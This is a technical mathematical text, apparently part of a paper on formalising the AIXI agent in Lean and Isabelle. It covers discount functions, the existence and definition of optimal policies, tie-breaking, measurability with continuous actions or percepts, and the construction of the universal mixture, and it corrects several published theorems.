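The last row rules out CertRL, MDPLib and the verified approximation algorithm, but not Isabelle's general theory, which allows countably many states. That library's reward depends only on the state and action, while AIXI's arrives with the next percept. Averaging AIXI's reward over that percept makes it fit the library and leaves every expected value unchanged. The missing probability goes to a permanent stopped state with reward 0. Martin and colleagues proved that this doesn't change the recursive value. It would change $W$, whose rewards can disappear later, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express that.

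For geometric weights $\gamma^t$, Isabelle's theorems then apply directly. The library gives weight 1 to the next reward at every state, so AIXI's normalised value is $1-\gamma$ times the library's. A stationary policy on histories is a full-history policy. The library's optimal policy is optimal from every state, and therefore at every history, including those that the agent or the environment would never produce. The theorems don't require the transition probabilities to be computable, so they also apply to the belief $\xi$.

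Other discount functions need new proofs. A formaliser can multiply the reward at time $t$ by $\gamma_t$ and set the library's constant factor $l$ to 1. This works better than keeping $l<1$ and multiplying the reward by $\gamma_t/l^t$ to correct for it, because with weights $1/(t(t+1))$ the corrected rewards grow without bound and violate the library's reward hypothesis. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz define the value of a policy and the Bellman operator for any $l\ge0$, and prove that the operator preserves order, before they assume $l<1$, so a formaliser can reuse that part. The later theorem that the fixed point is unique among *bounded* functions is false for $l=1$, because of the postponed payment, so the bound $\Gamma_t$ has to replace boundedness.

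Error guarantees are harder to transfer. When the approximation algorithm's weights converge, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz bound the distance between its estimate and the optimal value by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the *Bellman error*, so a small Bellman error means a good estimate. The Bellman error is the largest difference between the estimate and the result of applying the Bellman operator to it.

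With weights $1/(t(t+1))$, a small Bellman error no longer guarantees that an estimate is close to the true value. Suppose an environment never stops and always gives a reward of 0, and the estimate of the normalised value at time $t$ is $t/M$ up to time $M$ and 1 afterwards. Before time $M$, the estimate satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. From time $M$ on, the Bellman error is $1/(t+1)$, which is at most $1/(M+1)$. A large $M$ makes this error arbitrarily small, but the estimate is still 1 from time $M$ on, while the true value is 0.

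## Whether an optimal policy exists, and which one AIXI is

The best value at a history is the supremum of the values of all policies, and a supremum need not be the value of any policy. The definition of AIXI therefore needs a proof that some policy attains the best value.

Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with no optimal policy. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The first time it takes action 1, in cycle $t$, it gets a reward of $1-1/t$. Every other reward is 0, and there is no discounting. The reward for first taking action 1 is 0.5 in cycle 2, 0.9 in cycle 10 and 0.99 in cycle 100. The supremum of the value over all policies is 1, but no policy attains it, because waiting one more cycle always gives a slightly larger reward and waiting forever gives none. The cash-in environment has the same structure, but the agent failed there because it looked only two cycles ahead, whereas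 here even an agent that considers the whole future has no optimal policy.

A policy can still be arbitrarily close to optimal. For example, one that takes action 1 at the first opportunity from cycle 100 onwards is within 0.01 of the best value at every history.

With a summable discount, a best plan exists again. If the weights are $2^{-t}$, action 1 earns 1/8 when taken in cycle 2, 1/12 when taken in cycle 3 and less when taken later, so the agent should wait for one cycle and then take action 1.

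### Existence by compactness

*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves that an optimal policy exists by maximising a continuous value over a compact set of policies. The set is compact because a policy can decide in only finitely many ways up to any given cycle. For summable weights, the value $V$ is continuous because if two policies first differ in cycle $T$, their unnormalised values from the start differ by at most $\Gamma_T$, which tends to 0.

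Lattimore and Hutter assume that the environment never stops, but the argument doesn't need this assumption for $V$, so it also covers AIXI's belief $\xi$. They also allow the reward to be any real number from 0 to 1, which makes the set of policies non-compact if a policy must have a decision for every reward in that range. AIXI avoids this problem because its percept set is finite.

Later papers cite the theorem under two numbers. Leike and Hutter call it Theorem 10, its number in the 2013 manuscript. Wyeth and Hutter cite it as Theorem 8 of that manuscript, but 8 is the number of the corresponding theorem in the 2011 conference paper. The mix-up matters because the two theorems differ, and the 2011 one is false as stated.

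The error concerns weights without a finite sum. In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter allowed such weights if, for each policy, the expected reward still to come tends to 0. Wyeth and Hutter's environment meets this condition because a policy earns no reward after it takes action 1, and none at all if it never takes that action. The 2011 theorem therefore implies that this environment has an optimal policy, but it has none. The proof of continuity compares one policy with others that approach it, but applies the condition as if those policies stayed fixed.

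The 2013 version requires the *largest* expected remaining reward over all policies to tend to 0. In Wyeth and Hutter's environment this quantity is always 1, so the corrected theorem doesn't apply. Summable weights satisfy both conditions, so the error doesn't affect AIXI.

Another limitation of the proof does matter for AIXI. The proof maximises the value only from the empty history, but Leike and Hutter cite it for a policy that is optimal at every history. For $V$, compactness can provide such a policy with some extra work. Go through any finite list of histories from shortest to longest, and at each one, make the policy follow an optimal continuation from there on. Under $V$, a better continuation after a longer history never lowers the value at a shorter one, so the resulting policy is optimal at every history on the list. For each history, the policies that are optimal there form a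 closed set, and any finitely many of these sets have a common member. By compactness, all of the sets have a common member, which is a policy that is optimal at every history.

Wyeth and Hutter use compactness to show that their agent exists whenever the utility function is continuous, because policies that agree for a long time then have nearly the same value.

### Existence by choosing a best action at every history

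A more direct proof starts from the Bellman equation. Let $J^*(h)$ be the best unnormalised value at a history $h$ of $t-1$ cycles. Since there are finitely many actions, at least one attains the maximum in the equation. Let $\pi^*(h)$ be such an action. Writing $a$ for $\pi^*(h)$, we have

$$J^*(h)=\sum_e\nu(e\mid ha)\big[\gamma_t\,r(e)+J^*(hae)\big].$$

The value $J^{\pi^*}$ of the policy $\pi^*$ satisfies the same equation. Subtracting the two equations cancels the rewards, so the difference between $J^*$ and $J^{\pi^*}$ at $h$ is a weighted sum of the differences one cycle later, with nonnegative weights that add up to at most 1. After $n$ cycles the differences are at most $\Gamma_{t+n}$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows. Hence $J^{\pi^*}(h)=J^*(h)$.

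This holds for every $h$, so $\pi^*$ is optimal at every history, including those it would never produce. The proof needs no topology on policies, so it is the easier one to formalise.

A policy that always takes a best action may not be optimal, so defining the optimal policy that way can't replace the subtraction step. Wyeth and Hutter's environment is a counterexample. Before the agent has used action 1, the best value after waiting is 1, and the value of acting now is $1-1/t$. Waiting is therefore the only best action at every such history, so an agent that always takes the best action waits forever and earns 0.

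Taking *nearly* best actions can fail in the same way, even with a summable discount. Suppose that "go" gives a reward of 2/3 in this cycle and every later one, while "stay" gives 0 and leaves the choice open. With weights $1/(t(t+1))$, staying for one cycle lowers the best normalised value by $2/(3(t+1))$, which is less than 0.01 from cycle 66 onwards. An agent that accepts any action within 0.01 of the best can therefore stay in every cycle from 66 onwards and get no reward.

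Leike and Hutter's construction of an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy, whose value is always less than $\varepsilon$ below the best, has this gap. It rounds the actions' values to a grid with fixed spacing and breaks ties by a fixed order. In this environment, the values of "stay" and "go" eventually round to the same number, and the agent stays forever if the order ranks "stay" above "go". Reducing the tolerance to $\varepsilon2^{-t}$ in cycle $t$ closes the gap, because the losses from cycle $t$ onwards add up to at most $\varepsilon2^{1-t}$.

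### Where a policy has to be optimal

We can require an optimal policy to have the best value from the start, at every history it reaches with positive probability, or at every history. The two-cycle example with actions L and R has 128 full-history policies. The table shows how many meet each of these three requirements, using the convention $x/0=0$ at impossible histories.

| Best value required | Decisions this fixes | Policies |
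|---|---|---|
| From the start | L first, then L after reward 1 and R after reward 0 | 16 |
| At every history the policy reaches with positive probability | The same three | 16 |
| At every history | Also L after "R, reward 0.4" | 8 |

For $V$, the first two requirements are always equivalent. Suppose a policy reaches $h$ with probability $p>0$ and its normalised value there is $d$ below the best. Switching to an optimal continuation at $h$ would raise its unnormalised value from the start by $p\,\Gamma_t\,d$. So a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal at every history it reaches with positive probability while some discount weight remains. Wyeth and Hutter note that, for the Choquet value too, a maximising policy stays optimal except with probability 0.

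Published definitions differ on which requirement they impose, sometimes within one paper. Leike and Hutter call a policy optimal if it attains the best value at every history. They define AIXI as an optimal policy, but write it as $\arg\max_\pi$ of the value at the empty history and then describe it as taking a best action at each history. Wyeth and Hutter maximise the value at the empty history. In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter defined the optimal policy at $h$ separately for each $h$, as the one that maximises the value at $h$. Their definition has the same type mismatch as Catt's definition of AIXI.

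In 2013 they instead defined a set of optimal policies for each discount vector without naming a history, but their theorem on time consistency requires one. They call a discount scheme consistent if the weights used at any two times give the same set of optimal policies. The theorem constrains the weights used at time $k$ only for rewards from time $k$ onwards. If "optimal" meant optimal from the start, the time-$k$ weights on earlier rewards would also affect which policies are optimal, and the theorem would fail. So the definition has to compare policies only at histories that have already lasted $k-1$ cycles.

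An agent that follows one $V$-optimal policy from its first cycle onwards gets the same expected reward under all these definitions. The choice of definition matters for theorems about what AIXI would do if it took over from another policy or had itself made a mistake. A formal definition for $V$ should require the policy to be optimal at every history, since such a policy exists and also meets the weaker requirements.

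### No policy is always optimal for the iterative value

For the iterative value $W$, in which a stop cancels earlier rewards, the requirements can conflict. Consider an environment in which every action gives a reward of 1 in the first cycle. In the second cycle, $\alpha$ gives 0 and the interaction continues, while $\beta$ stops the interaction with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives 0.1 and continues. All later rewards are 0. With weights $2^{-t}$, the unnormalised values are:

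| Action in cycle 2 | $W$ from the start | $W$ after cycle 1 | $V$ from the start | $V$ after cycle 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2625 | 0.0125 | 0.5125 | 0.0125 |

From the start, $\beta$ puts the first reward at risk, so its $W$ is $\tfrac12(0.5+0.025)=0.2625$. After the first cycle, $W$ counts only future rewards, so a stop no longer puts the first reward at risk, and $\beta$ is better. A policy with the best $W$ from the start must therefore take $\alpha$ in the second cycle, while a policy with the best $W$ after the first cycle must take $\beta$. Each history has a policy with the best $W$, but no policy has the best $W$ at both. Under $V$, $\beta$ is better at both.

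The replacement argument for $V$ fails here because a better continuation after the first cycle *lowers* the value from the start.

This contradicts a statement by Leike and Hutter. They define optimality with the iterative value (which they write as $V$), require a policy to be optimal at every history, and state that such a policy exists for every environment in their class. The test environment belongs to that class, and its rewards and weights satisfy their assumptions. The theorem they cite covers only environments that never stop, for which $W$ and $V$ are equal. Their statement is correct for the recursive value.

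The problem can also affect AIXI itself. Leike and Hutter build universal mixtures by combining an ordinary one with an environment of their choice. If we give the test environment 99% of the weight and an ordinary $\xi$ the remaining 1%, the result is also universal. The 1% is too little to change either comparison, so no policy is $W$-optimal at every history under this mixture. Leike and Hutter's two formulas for AIXI then define different agents. The one that maximises the value from the start takes $\alpha$ in the second cycle, and the one that takes the best action at each history takes $\beta$.

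Hutter's equation for a fixed lifetime has the same problem, even with $m=2$. In the first cycle, its square bracket contains $r_1+r_2$, and only programs that print both percepts count. Planning to take $\alpha$ is worth 1 and planning to take $\beta$ is worth $\tfrac12\cdot1.1=0.55$, so the agent plans to take $\alpha$. In the second cycle, the bracket contains only $r_2$, so $\alpha$ is worth 0 and $\beta$ is worth 0.05, and the agent takes $\beta$. Leaving out earlier rewards is harmless if the environment never stops, but if it can stop, the agent's actions still affect how much weight those rewards get.

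There are two ways to repair the equation. One is to use the recursion for $V_k$, which gives $\beta$ a higher value than $\alpha$ in both cycles (1.05 against 1, then 0.05 against 0). The other is to keep the iterative value but include the rewards already received. In the discounted version, $\alpha$ then has value 0.5 and $\beta$ has value 0.2625 after the first cycle, the same as at the start.

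When past rewards are included, choosing a best action at every history is optimal for $W$ too. The best total at a history is the maximum, over actions, of the average best total one cycle later. After $m$ cycles, the best total exceeds the rewards received so far by at most $\Gamma_{m+1}$. Following best actions for $m$ cycles therefore achieves the best total to within an error that tends to 0 as $m$ grows. Wyeth and Hutter's general definition also includes the past. After observing a history, their agent maximises the utility of the *whole* history, averaged over its continuations.

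### Ties

Hutter wrote that the equation for AIXI "completely and uniquely" determines the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't when two actions have the same value. For the recursive value, let $A^*(h)$ be the set of actions that attain the maximum at $h$. A deterministic policy is optimal at every history exactly when

$$\pi(h)\in A^*(h)\qquad\text{for every }h.$$

A random policy is optimal exactly when it gives probability 1 to $A^*(h)$ at every $h$. "AIXI" therefore names a set of policies, with a free choice at every history where actions tie. If actions tie at infinitely many histories, the set is uncountable. There are always infinitely many such histories with a fixed lifetime and at least two actions, because all actions tie once the lifetime is over.

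Leike and Hutter call the choice between tied actions irrelevant. It doesn't affect the expected reward under the agent's belief, but it can change the reward the agent actually gets. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under one, L always gives reward 1 and R always gives 0, and under the other it is the reverse. The actions tie in the first cycle, but if the first hypothesis is true, an agent that starts with R misses the reward that L would have given.

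Ties also matter when an agent's discounting is inconsistent over time. Lattimore and Hutter point out that such an agent follows a different optimal policy in each cycle, and that how it breaks ties can change its total utility. Their 2013 definition of consistency no longer depends on how the agent breaks ties, because it compares sets of optimal policies instead of single actions.

A fixed order on the actions removes the ambiguity. In Leike and Hutter's rule, the agent takes action $a$ if $a$ is strictly better than every earlier action in the order and at least as good as every later one. Exactly one action satisfies this at each history, so the rule defines a single policy.

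A formal text can instead define optimality as a property and leave the choice open. In Lean, with types `Policy` and `History` and a value function `V`, this takes two lines:

```lean
def IsOptimal (V : Policy → History → ℝ) (π : Policy) : Prop :=
  ∀ h π', V π' h ≤ V π h
```

The definition compares policies directly, so it doesn't need a supremum or a convention for unbounded sets. The existence theorem is a separate statement that some `π` satisfies `IsOptimal V π`.

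A choice function can name one policy with this property. Lean's `Classical.choose` takes a proof that an optimal policy exists and returns one. Isabelle's `SOME` operator requires no such proof. In Wyeth and Hutter's environment, which has no optimal policy, it would return an unspecified policy that a careless reader might mistake for an optimal one. Even when an optimal policy exists, one can prove only those facts about the chosen policy that hold for every optimal policy. If L and R tie, for example, one can't prove which of them it takes, so a theorem about a particular action needs an explicit order on the actions to break the tie.

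If optimality is defined as a property, we must also state in each theorem which optimal policies it covers. Leike and Hutter prove that *no* optimal policy for $\xi$ is computable. Their upper bounds on how hard an optimal policy is to compute hold for *some* optimal policy, the one that follows the order. One of their lower bounds assumes a *particular* order. In that proof, $\alpha$ always has value 0, and $\beta$ has a positive value exactly when the answer to a hard question is yes. The agent's action reveals the answer if it prefers $\alpha$ in ties, but if it prefers $\beta$, it takes $\beta$ whatever the answer is.

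## Measurability when actions or percepts are not finite

Hutter assumes finite sets of actions and percepts, so every function of a finite history is measurable. Many tasks don't fit this assumption, such as those where a steering angle or a reward may be any number in an interval. A formaliser then has to prove that each function in the chain of maxima and averages is measurable, because otherwise the next average is undefined.

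The recursion for the best value works if either the set of actions or the set of percepts is countable, but it can fail if both are uncountable.

### Real-valued rewards with finitely many actions

Suppose there are finitely many actions, and a percept is a real number or a list of real numbers. The *Borel sets* are the members of the sigma-algebra that the open sets generate, and a real-valued function $f$ is *Borel measurable* if $\{f>c\}$ is a Borel set for every $c$. Let the environment be a Markov kernel, and let the reward be a Borel measurable function of the percept with values between 0 and 1. In the recursion for the best value up to cycle $m$, an integral replaces the sum over percepts:

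$$J_m(h)=\max_{a}\int_{\mathcal E}\big[\gamma_t\,r(e)+J_m(hae)\big]\,\nu(de\mid ha).$$

The proof of measurability works backwards from the last cycle. If $J_m$ is Borel measurable at histories one cycle longer, then for each action the integral is a Borel measurable function of $h$. The maximum exceeds $c$ exactly when one of these integrals does, so $\{J_m>c\}$ is a finite union of Borel sets. As $m$ grows, $J_m$ rises to the best value $J^*$, so $\{J^*>c\}$ is the union of the sets $\{J_m>c\}$ and $J^*$ is Borel measurable too.

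The return of a single history is measurable too, by a theorem on infinite sums in Mathlib's *The Borel sigma-algebra on Polish spaces*.

The policy must also be measurable. Suppose actions L and R are both optimal at every history. A policy that takes L when the first reward lies in some non-measurable set, and R otherwise, is always optimal, but the probability that it takes L may be undefined. Applying Lean's `Classical.choose` separately at each history doesn't rule this policy out. Breaking ties by a fixed order on the actions does, because finitely many inequalities between measurable functions then define the set of histories at which the policy takes a given action.

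Lean Machine Learning solves a small instance of this problem for UCB, a bandit algorithm that picks the slot machine with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus for being seldom tried. Since the rewards are real numbers, the library uses a function called `measurableArgmax` to choose among the finitely many machines. It then proves that the choice is a measurable function of the history, which its constructor for deterministic policies requires.

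With a countable list of actions, $\{\sup>c\}$ is a countable union of Borel sets, so the supremum is still Borel measurable. There may be no action that attains the supremum, but the agent can take the first action on the list whose value is within some tolerance of it. If the tolerance shrinks fast enough over time, the policy is nearly optimal.

Unbounded rewards cause a different problem. *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control* (Shreve and Bertsekas, 1978) gives an example with costs, restated here with rewards. In the first cycle, the reward is $-k$ with probability proportional to $1/k^2$, for $k=1,2,3,\ldots$, so its expectation is $-\infty$. In the second cycle, the agent names any real number and receives it as a reward. A policy that always names the same number has an expected total of $-\infty$, however large the number.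 But the recursion evaluates the second cycle first, where the supremum is $+\infty$, and adding this to any first reward gives $+\infty$. Lean's real-valued integral would give the first reward an expectation of 0, because the reward isn't integrable. A formal definition should therefore require bounded rewards.

### Where the recursion fails

The recursion still works with infinitely many actions if there are only countably many percepts and the policy is deterministic. Every average is then a sum, and sums need no measurability conditions, as Bertsekas and Shreve point out in *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming*. If the policy draws its action at random from a continuum, the average over actions is an integral, which does need them.

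When the action and percept sets are both uncountable, defining the best value as a supremum over policies does not guarantee that it is measurable. For each number $s$ in a set $N$ of real numbers, let $f_s(x)$ be 1 if $x=s$ and 0 otherwise. Each $f_s$ is Borel measurable, but their supremum is 1 exactly on $N$, so it is not Borel measurable if $N$ is not a Borel set. The recursion instead takes a supremum over actions, one cycle at a time, but the result may still not be Borel measurable, even when the environment and the rewards are.

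Consider an environment with two cycles and no discounting. In the first cycle, the action has no effect, and the agent observes a number $x$ drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. In the second, it picks a number $a$ in $[0,1]$ and gets a reward of 1 if the point $(x,a)$ lies in a fixed Borel set $B$ in the unit square, and 0 otherwise.

1. After observing $x$, the agent can get a reward of 1 if some $a$ puts $(x,a)$ in $B$. The best value $J(x)$ is 1 for such $x$ and 0 for all others.
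2. The set $D=\{x:J(x)=1\}$ is therefore the projection of $B$ onto the $x$-axis. In general, $\{\sup_a f(x,a)>c\}$ is the projection of $\{f>c\}$.
3. The projection of a Borel set need not be Borel. Projection preserves countable unions but not complements, since the same $x$ can lie below a point in $B$ and a point outside it. For some Borel sets $B$, the set $D$ isn't Borel.
4. The best value from the start is the average of $J(x)$, which is the probability of $D$. If the uniform distribution is defined only on Borel sets, $D$ has no probability.

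The reward in the second cycle comes from a 1965 example by David Blackwell. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2023) uses this example to show why the Bellman equation needs extra conditions.

The same example has no Borel measurable policy that is nearly optimal everywhere. Suppose a Borel measurable function $g$ chose, for every $x$, an action $g(x)$ whose value is within 1/2 of the best. The reward is 0 or 1, so $(x,g(x))$ would lie in $B$ for every $x$ in $D$. Then $D$ would equal $\{x:(x,g(x))\in B\}$, which is a Borel set because $g$ and $B$ are Borel. But $B$ was chosen so that $D$ is not Borel.

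Blackwell's 1965 paper on discounted dynamic programming introduced a framework that Strauch later refined. Shreve and Bertsekas explain that in this framework, for any probability distribution $p$ over starting states and any $\varepsilon>0$, some Borel measurable policy still comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value at $p$-almost every starting state. The policy depends on $p$, which they consider a serious drawback because $p$ may be unknown or may change.

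This matters less if AIXI's policy only has to be optimal from the start, because AIXI always starts from the empty history. Bertsekas and Shreve state that, for any single starting point and a finite horizon, allowing a larger class of measurable policies doesn't change the best value. The truncation bound extends this to summable discounts. But if one policy has to be nearly optimal at every history, as Leike and Hutter's definition requires, Borel measurable policies may not be enough.

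### Models that depend on the whole history

*Foundations of Non-stationary Dynamic Programming with Discrete Time Parameter* (Hinderer, 1970) is the closest classical match to AIXI. Its transition probabilities and rewards can depend on the time and on the whole history. AIXI's environments fit this model if each percept counts as a state and any missing probability is assigned to a stop symbol. Any discount function fits too, because the weight $\gamma_t$ can be part of the reward at time $t$. Hinderer treats countable and general state spaces separately and uses optimality at almost every starting state.

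One can also turn each history into a state, as with the Isabelle library for Markov decision processes. Bandini and Keller (2024) similarly pair a model that depends on past states and controls with a corresponding stationary model.

Jaśkiewicz, Matkowski and Nowak (2011), in *Persistently Optimal Policies in Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Generalized Discounting*, build on Hinderer's approach. They call a policy *persistently optimal* if it attains the best value after every history, which Leike and Hutter also require. They prove that a persistently optimal Borel measurable policy exists if each state's set of available actions is compact and either of two sets of continuity conditions holds.

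A function is *upper semicontinuous* if its value at a limit point is never below the limit of its values along a sequence approaching that point. This rules out rewards that increase towards a limit and then drop. For example, if an action $a$ in $[0,1]$ gives a reward of $a$ when $a<1/2$ and 0 otherwise, the supremum is 1/2, but no action attains it.

The first set of conditions requires that, for each fixed state, the reward be upper semicontinuous in the action and the probability of every Borel set of next states be continuous in the action. These conditions can't hold for AIXI when states are histories and actions form a continuum, because the next history records the action exactly. For example, the probability that the recorded action is 0.3 is 1 if the agent takes 0.3 and 0 if it takes any other action, even 0.3001.

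The second set of conditions assumes less about the probabilities but also requires continuity in the state. The expected value of every bounded continuous function of the next state must be continuous in the current state and action, and the reward must be upper semicontinuous in both. The set of available actions must also vary upper semicontinuously with the state, which it does whenever the agent always has the same actions. An environment that returns each action as the next percept satisfies the condition on probabilities.

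With these conditions, each $J_m$ is upper semicontinuous. $J_m$ differs from $J^*$ by at most $\Gamma_{m+1}$ at every history, so $J^*$ is upper semicontinuous too, and at every history some action attains the supremum. This argument works for every summable discount. The theorem of Jaśkiewicz and colleagues covers geometric weights and many non-linear discount functions, but its contraction condition makes it a poor fit for weights such as $1/(t(t+1))$.

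If the action set isn't compact, a different condition can still give nearly optimal Borel measurable policies. A theorem by Shreve and Bertsekas, translated from costs to rewards, assumes continuous dynamics and *lower* semicontinuous rewards, which can jump down but not up at a limit point. The reward that rises to 1/2 and then drops to 0 satisfies this condition. No action attains a reward of 1/2, but actions just below $a=1/2$ come arbitrarily close.

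### Universally measurable policies

Another repair does not require continuity and instead allows more sets and policies. An *analytic set* is a projection of a Borel set, so the set $D$ in the example is analytic. A set is *universally measurable* if, for every probability measure, it differs from some Borel set only by a set of probability zero. Every analytic set is universally measurable, so any probability measure on the Borel sets assigns $D$ exactly one probability, and the average in step 4 of the example exists.

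For this to work over many cycles, each step of the recursion has to stay within a suitable class of functions. Bertsekas and Shreve minimise costs. For rewards, the corresponding class consists of the *upper semianalytic* functions, for which $\{f>c\}$ is analytic for every $c$. The recursion preserves this class:

1. The sum of two upper semianalytic functions is upper semianalytic, so adding the next reward to the later value causes no problem.
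2. Averaging a bounded upper semianalytic function over a Borel measurable kernel gives another upper semianalytic function.
3. A supremum over actions projects analytic sets, and the projection of an analytic set is analytic.
4. As $m$ grows, $J_m$ rises to $J^*$, so $\{J^*>c\}$ is a countable union of analytic sets and therefore analytic.

Choosing the actions requires a *measurable selection theorem*. For any analytic set of pairs $(h,a)$, the Jankov–von Neumann theorem gives a suitably measurable function that maps each $h$ appearing in the set to an $a$ paired with it. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the value of action $a$ after history $h$, and divide the possible values into bands of width $\varepsilon$. For each band, the theorem gives a function that selects an action with a value above the band's lower edge wherever such an action exists. At each history, the policy uses the function for the band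 containing the best value, so its action is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

If every supremum has an action that attains it, a refinement of this argument picks such an action by composing a selection function with the best value $\sup_aQ(h,a)$. This is the reason for using universally measurable functions, since composing two of them always gives another. The functions measurable with respect to the sigma-algebra that the analytic sets generate form a smaller class, which is enough for a single selection, but composing two of them can give a function outside the class.

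*Universally Measurable Policies in Dynamic Programming* shows that when policies are allowed to be universally measurable, the optimality equation holds and some policy is nearly optimal at every state. Bertsekas and Shreve develop the full theory, including infinite horizons, in *Stochastic Optimal Control* (1978).

The method requires the recursion to take only suprema and averages. The negative of an upper semianalytic function need not be upper semianalytic, because the complement of an analytic set need not be analytic. The Choquet value also takes an infimum over continuations before the supremum over policies. With a continuum of percepts and an arbitrary Borel measurable utility, the standard axioms of set theory don't settle whether the resulting functions are always universally measurable. This problem doesn't arise for discounted rewards, because the worst continuation gives the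 smallest reward forever.

Bertsekas and Shreve also describe a way to avoid measurability conditions by using an *outer integral*, which approximates a function from above by measurable functions. It exists for every bounded function, but it is not always additive. For some non-measurable sets $N$ in $[0,1]$, the indicator functions of $N$ and its complement both have outer integral 1. Their outer integrals then add up to 2, although the sum of the two functions is the constant 1, which has integral 1.

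Lean's integral for non-negative functions is also defined for every such function, but it approximates from below, which gives 0 for both functions. Lean would therefore accept the recursion with this integral without a proof of measurability, although the recursion's values might not be expected rewards.

### What Lean and Isabelle contain

Mathlib already contains much of the theory of analytic sets. It has proofs that measurable maps send the measurable sets of a standard Borel space to analytic sets, which covers the projection in the example. It also has proofs that countable unions and intersections of analytic sets are analytic, and that an analytic set with an analytic complement is measurable. The file with these results contains no measurable selection theorem.

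FLT_Proofs' *Analytic Sets are NullMeasurableSet*, part of a Lean project on learning theory, proves that for every finite Borel measure on a complete separable metric space, each analytic set equals a measurable set up to a set of measure zero. This amounts to universal measurability. The proof approximates the analytic set from inside by compact sets, and the project offers it as a candidate for Mathlib. In Mathlib itself, Toledano (2026), in *Naming Suslin Spaces*, proposed a class of topological spaces that are analytic as a whole.

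Universally measurable policies don't fit the existing Lean types. Degenne built the proof of measurability into Mathlib's kernel type, so a policy on Borel histories must be Borel measurable. A formaliser could extend the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to universally measurable kernels or, for each starting history, replace the policy with a Borel measurable one that has the same value at that history.

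In Isabelle, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's library of Markov decision processes avoids these questions by assuming countably many states and actions.

### How general a formal AIXI can be

Throughout the table, rewards are bounded and measurable, weights are summable, and the environments' kernels are Markov after adding a stop symbol. "Borel" in the first two columns means any standard Borel space.

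| Actions | Percepts | Extra conditions | Best value | One policy for every history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Borel | None | Borel measurable | Optimal, Borel measurable |
| Countable | Borel | None | Borel measurable | Nearly optimal, Borel measurable |
| Any set | Countable | Deterministic policies | Needs no measurability | Nearly optimal |
| Compact metric space | Borel | Upper semicontinuous rewards and continuous kernels, in the whole history | Upper semicontinuous | Optimal, Borel measurable |
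| Borel | Borel | None | Upper semianalytic | Nearly optimal, universally measurable |

The first row gives the most generality for the least work. It allows camera images with real-valued pixels and any reward between 0 and 1. A Lean development of it needs only integrals, a measurable reward function and a fixed order on the actions. Lean Machine Learning already assumes standard Borel spaces in its theorems about sequences of actions and feedback. The last row would require a formal theory of semianalytic functions and measurable selection.

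If percepts form a continuum, the environment must also be defined as a one-step kernel rather than in the sequence form $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$. When each percept is a real number drawn from a continuous distribution, every exact percept sequence has probability 0. The sequence form is then always 0, so dividing to recover the one-step probabilities gives $0/0$.

The value function can be this general, but AIXI's own belief would need a new definition. Hutter's mixture weights programs by whether they print the exact percepts, and a program can print only finitely many symbols in each cycle, so the set of percepts it can print is countable.

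## The universal mixture and the computability results that depend on the definition

So far, $\nu$ could be any environment. AIXI is the case $\nu=\xi$, where $\xi$ is the universal mixture, a weighted sum over all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. Defining $\xi$ requires a list of these environments and a weight for each. These choices affect both what AIXI does and how uncomputable it is.

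### Listing every environment

A program that approximates $\xi$ from below must list the environments in the sum, but no program can check whether another program's outputs satisfy the chronological condition at every history. The standard solution for ordinary semimeasures is to correct every program's output instead of rejecting the bad programs, and it extends to environments with actions.

Let program $i$ produce rational guesses $\varphi_i(h,k)\ge0$ for the probability of each history $h$, which never decrease as the stage $k$ grows. At stage $k$, set the guess to 0 for histories of more than $k$ cycles, leave it unchanged for histories of exactly $k$ cycles, and correct the shorter ones from longest to shortest:

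$$\psi_i(h,k)=\max\Big(\varphi_i(h,k),\ \max_a\sum_e\psi_i(hae,k)\Big).$$

The maximum over actions ensures that the corrected guesses satisfy the chronological condition. The only remaining test is whether $\psi_i(\epsilon,k)\le1$ for the empty history. If a stage fails this test, the guesses from the previous stage (or zeros, if there was none) become final. Let $\nu_i$ be the limit.

If program $i$ already describes an environment, its corrected guesses never exceed the true probabilities, so no stage fails and the limit is that environment. Every index therefore gives an environment, and every environment in the class has an index. We can now define

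$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}w_i\,\nu_i(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),\qquad w_i>0,\quad\sum_iw_i\le1,$$

where the weights $w_i$ are lower semicomputable. The chronological condition is a linear inequality, so $\xi$ satisfies it too. Adding the first $k$ terms, with stage-$k$ guesses for the weights and probabilities, approximates $\xi$ from below. So $\xi$ is itself on the list. It also *dominates* every environment on the list, meaning that $\xi\ge w_i\nu_i$ everywhere.

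### Choices within the definition

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) defines $\xi$ as a sum over the class of environments, which literally means one term for each distinct function. The list of environments contains every function infinitely many times, and no program can decide whether two indices give the same function. The simple argument that $\xi$ is lower semicomputable therefore needs a sum over indices, in which a function's weight is the total weight of all its indices.

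The weights must also be chosen. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* suggests $w_i=1/(i(i+1))$, which depends heavily on the order of the list. Moving an entry from place 1 to place 1,000 cuts its weight from 1/2 to about a millionth. Wyeth and Hutter use $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for the environment $\nu$. In a sum over indices, this becomes $2^{-K(i)}$. Changing the reference machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, but a constant of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

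Leike and Hutter say only that the weights are proportional to $2^{-K}$, which shouldn't be read as an instruction to make them sum to exactly 1. Lower semicomputable weights that sum to 1 are computable, because each weight is 1 minus the sum of the others. $K$ could then be computed from their ratios, but $K$ isn't computable. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 wouldn't change the agent's actions, but it would invalidate the proof that $\xi$ is lower semicomputable.

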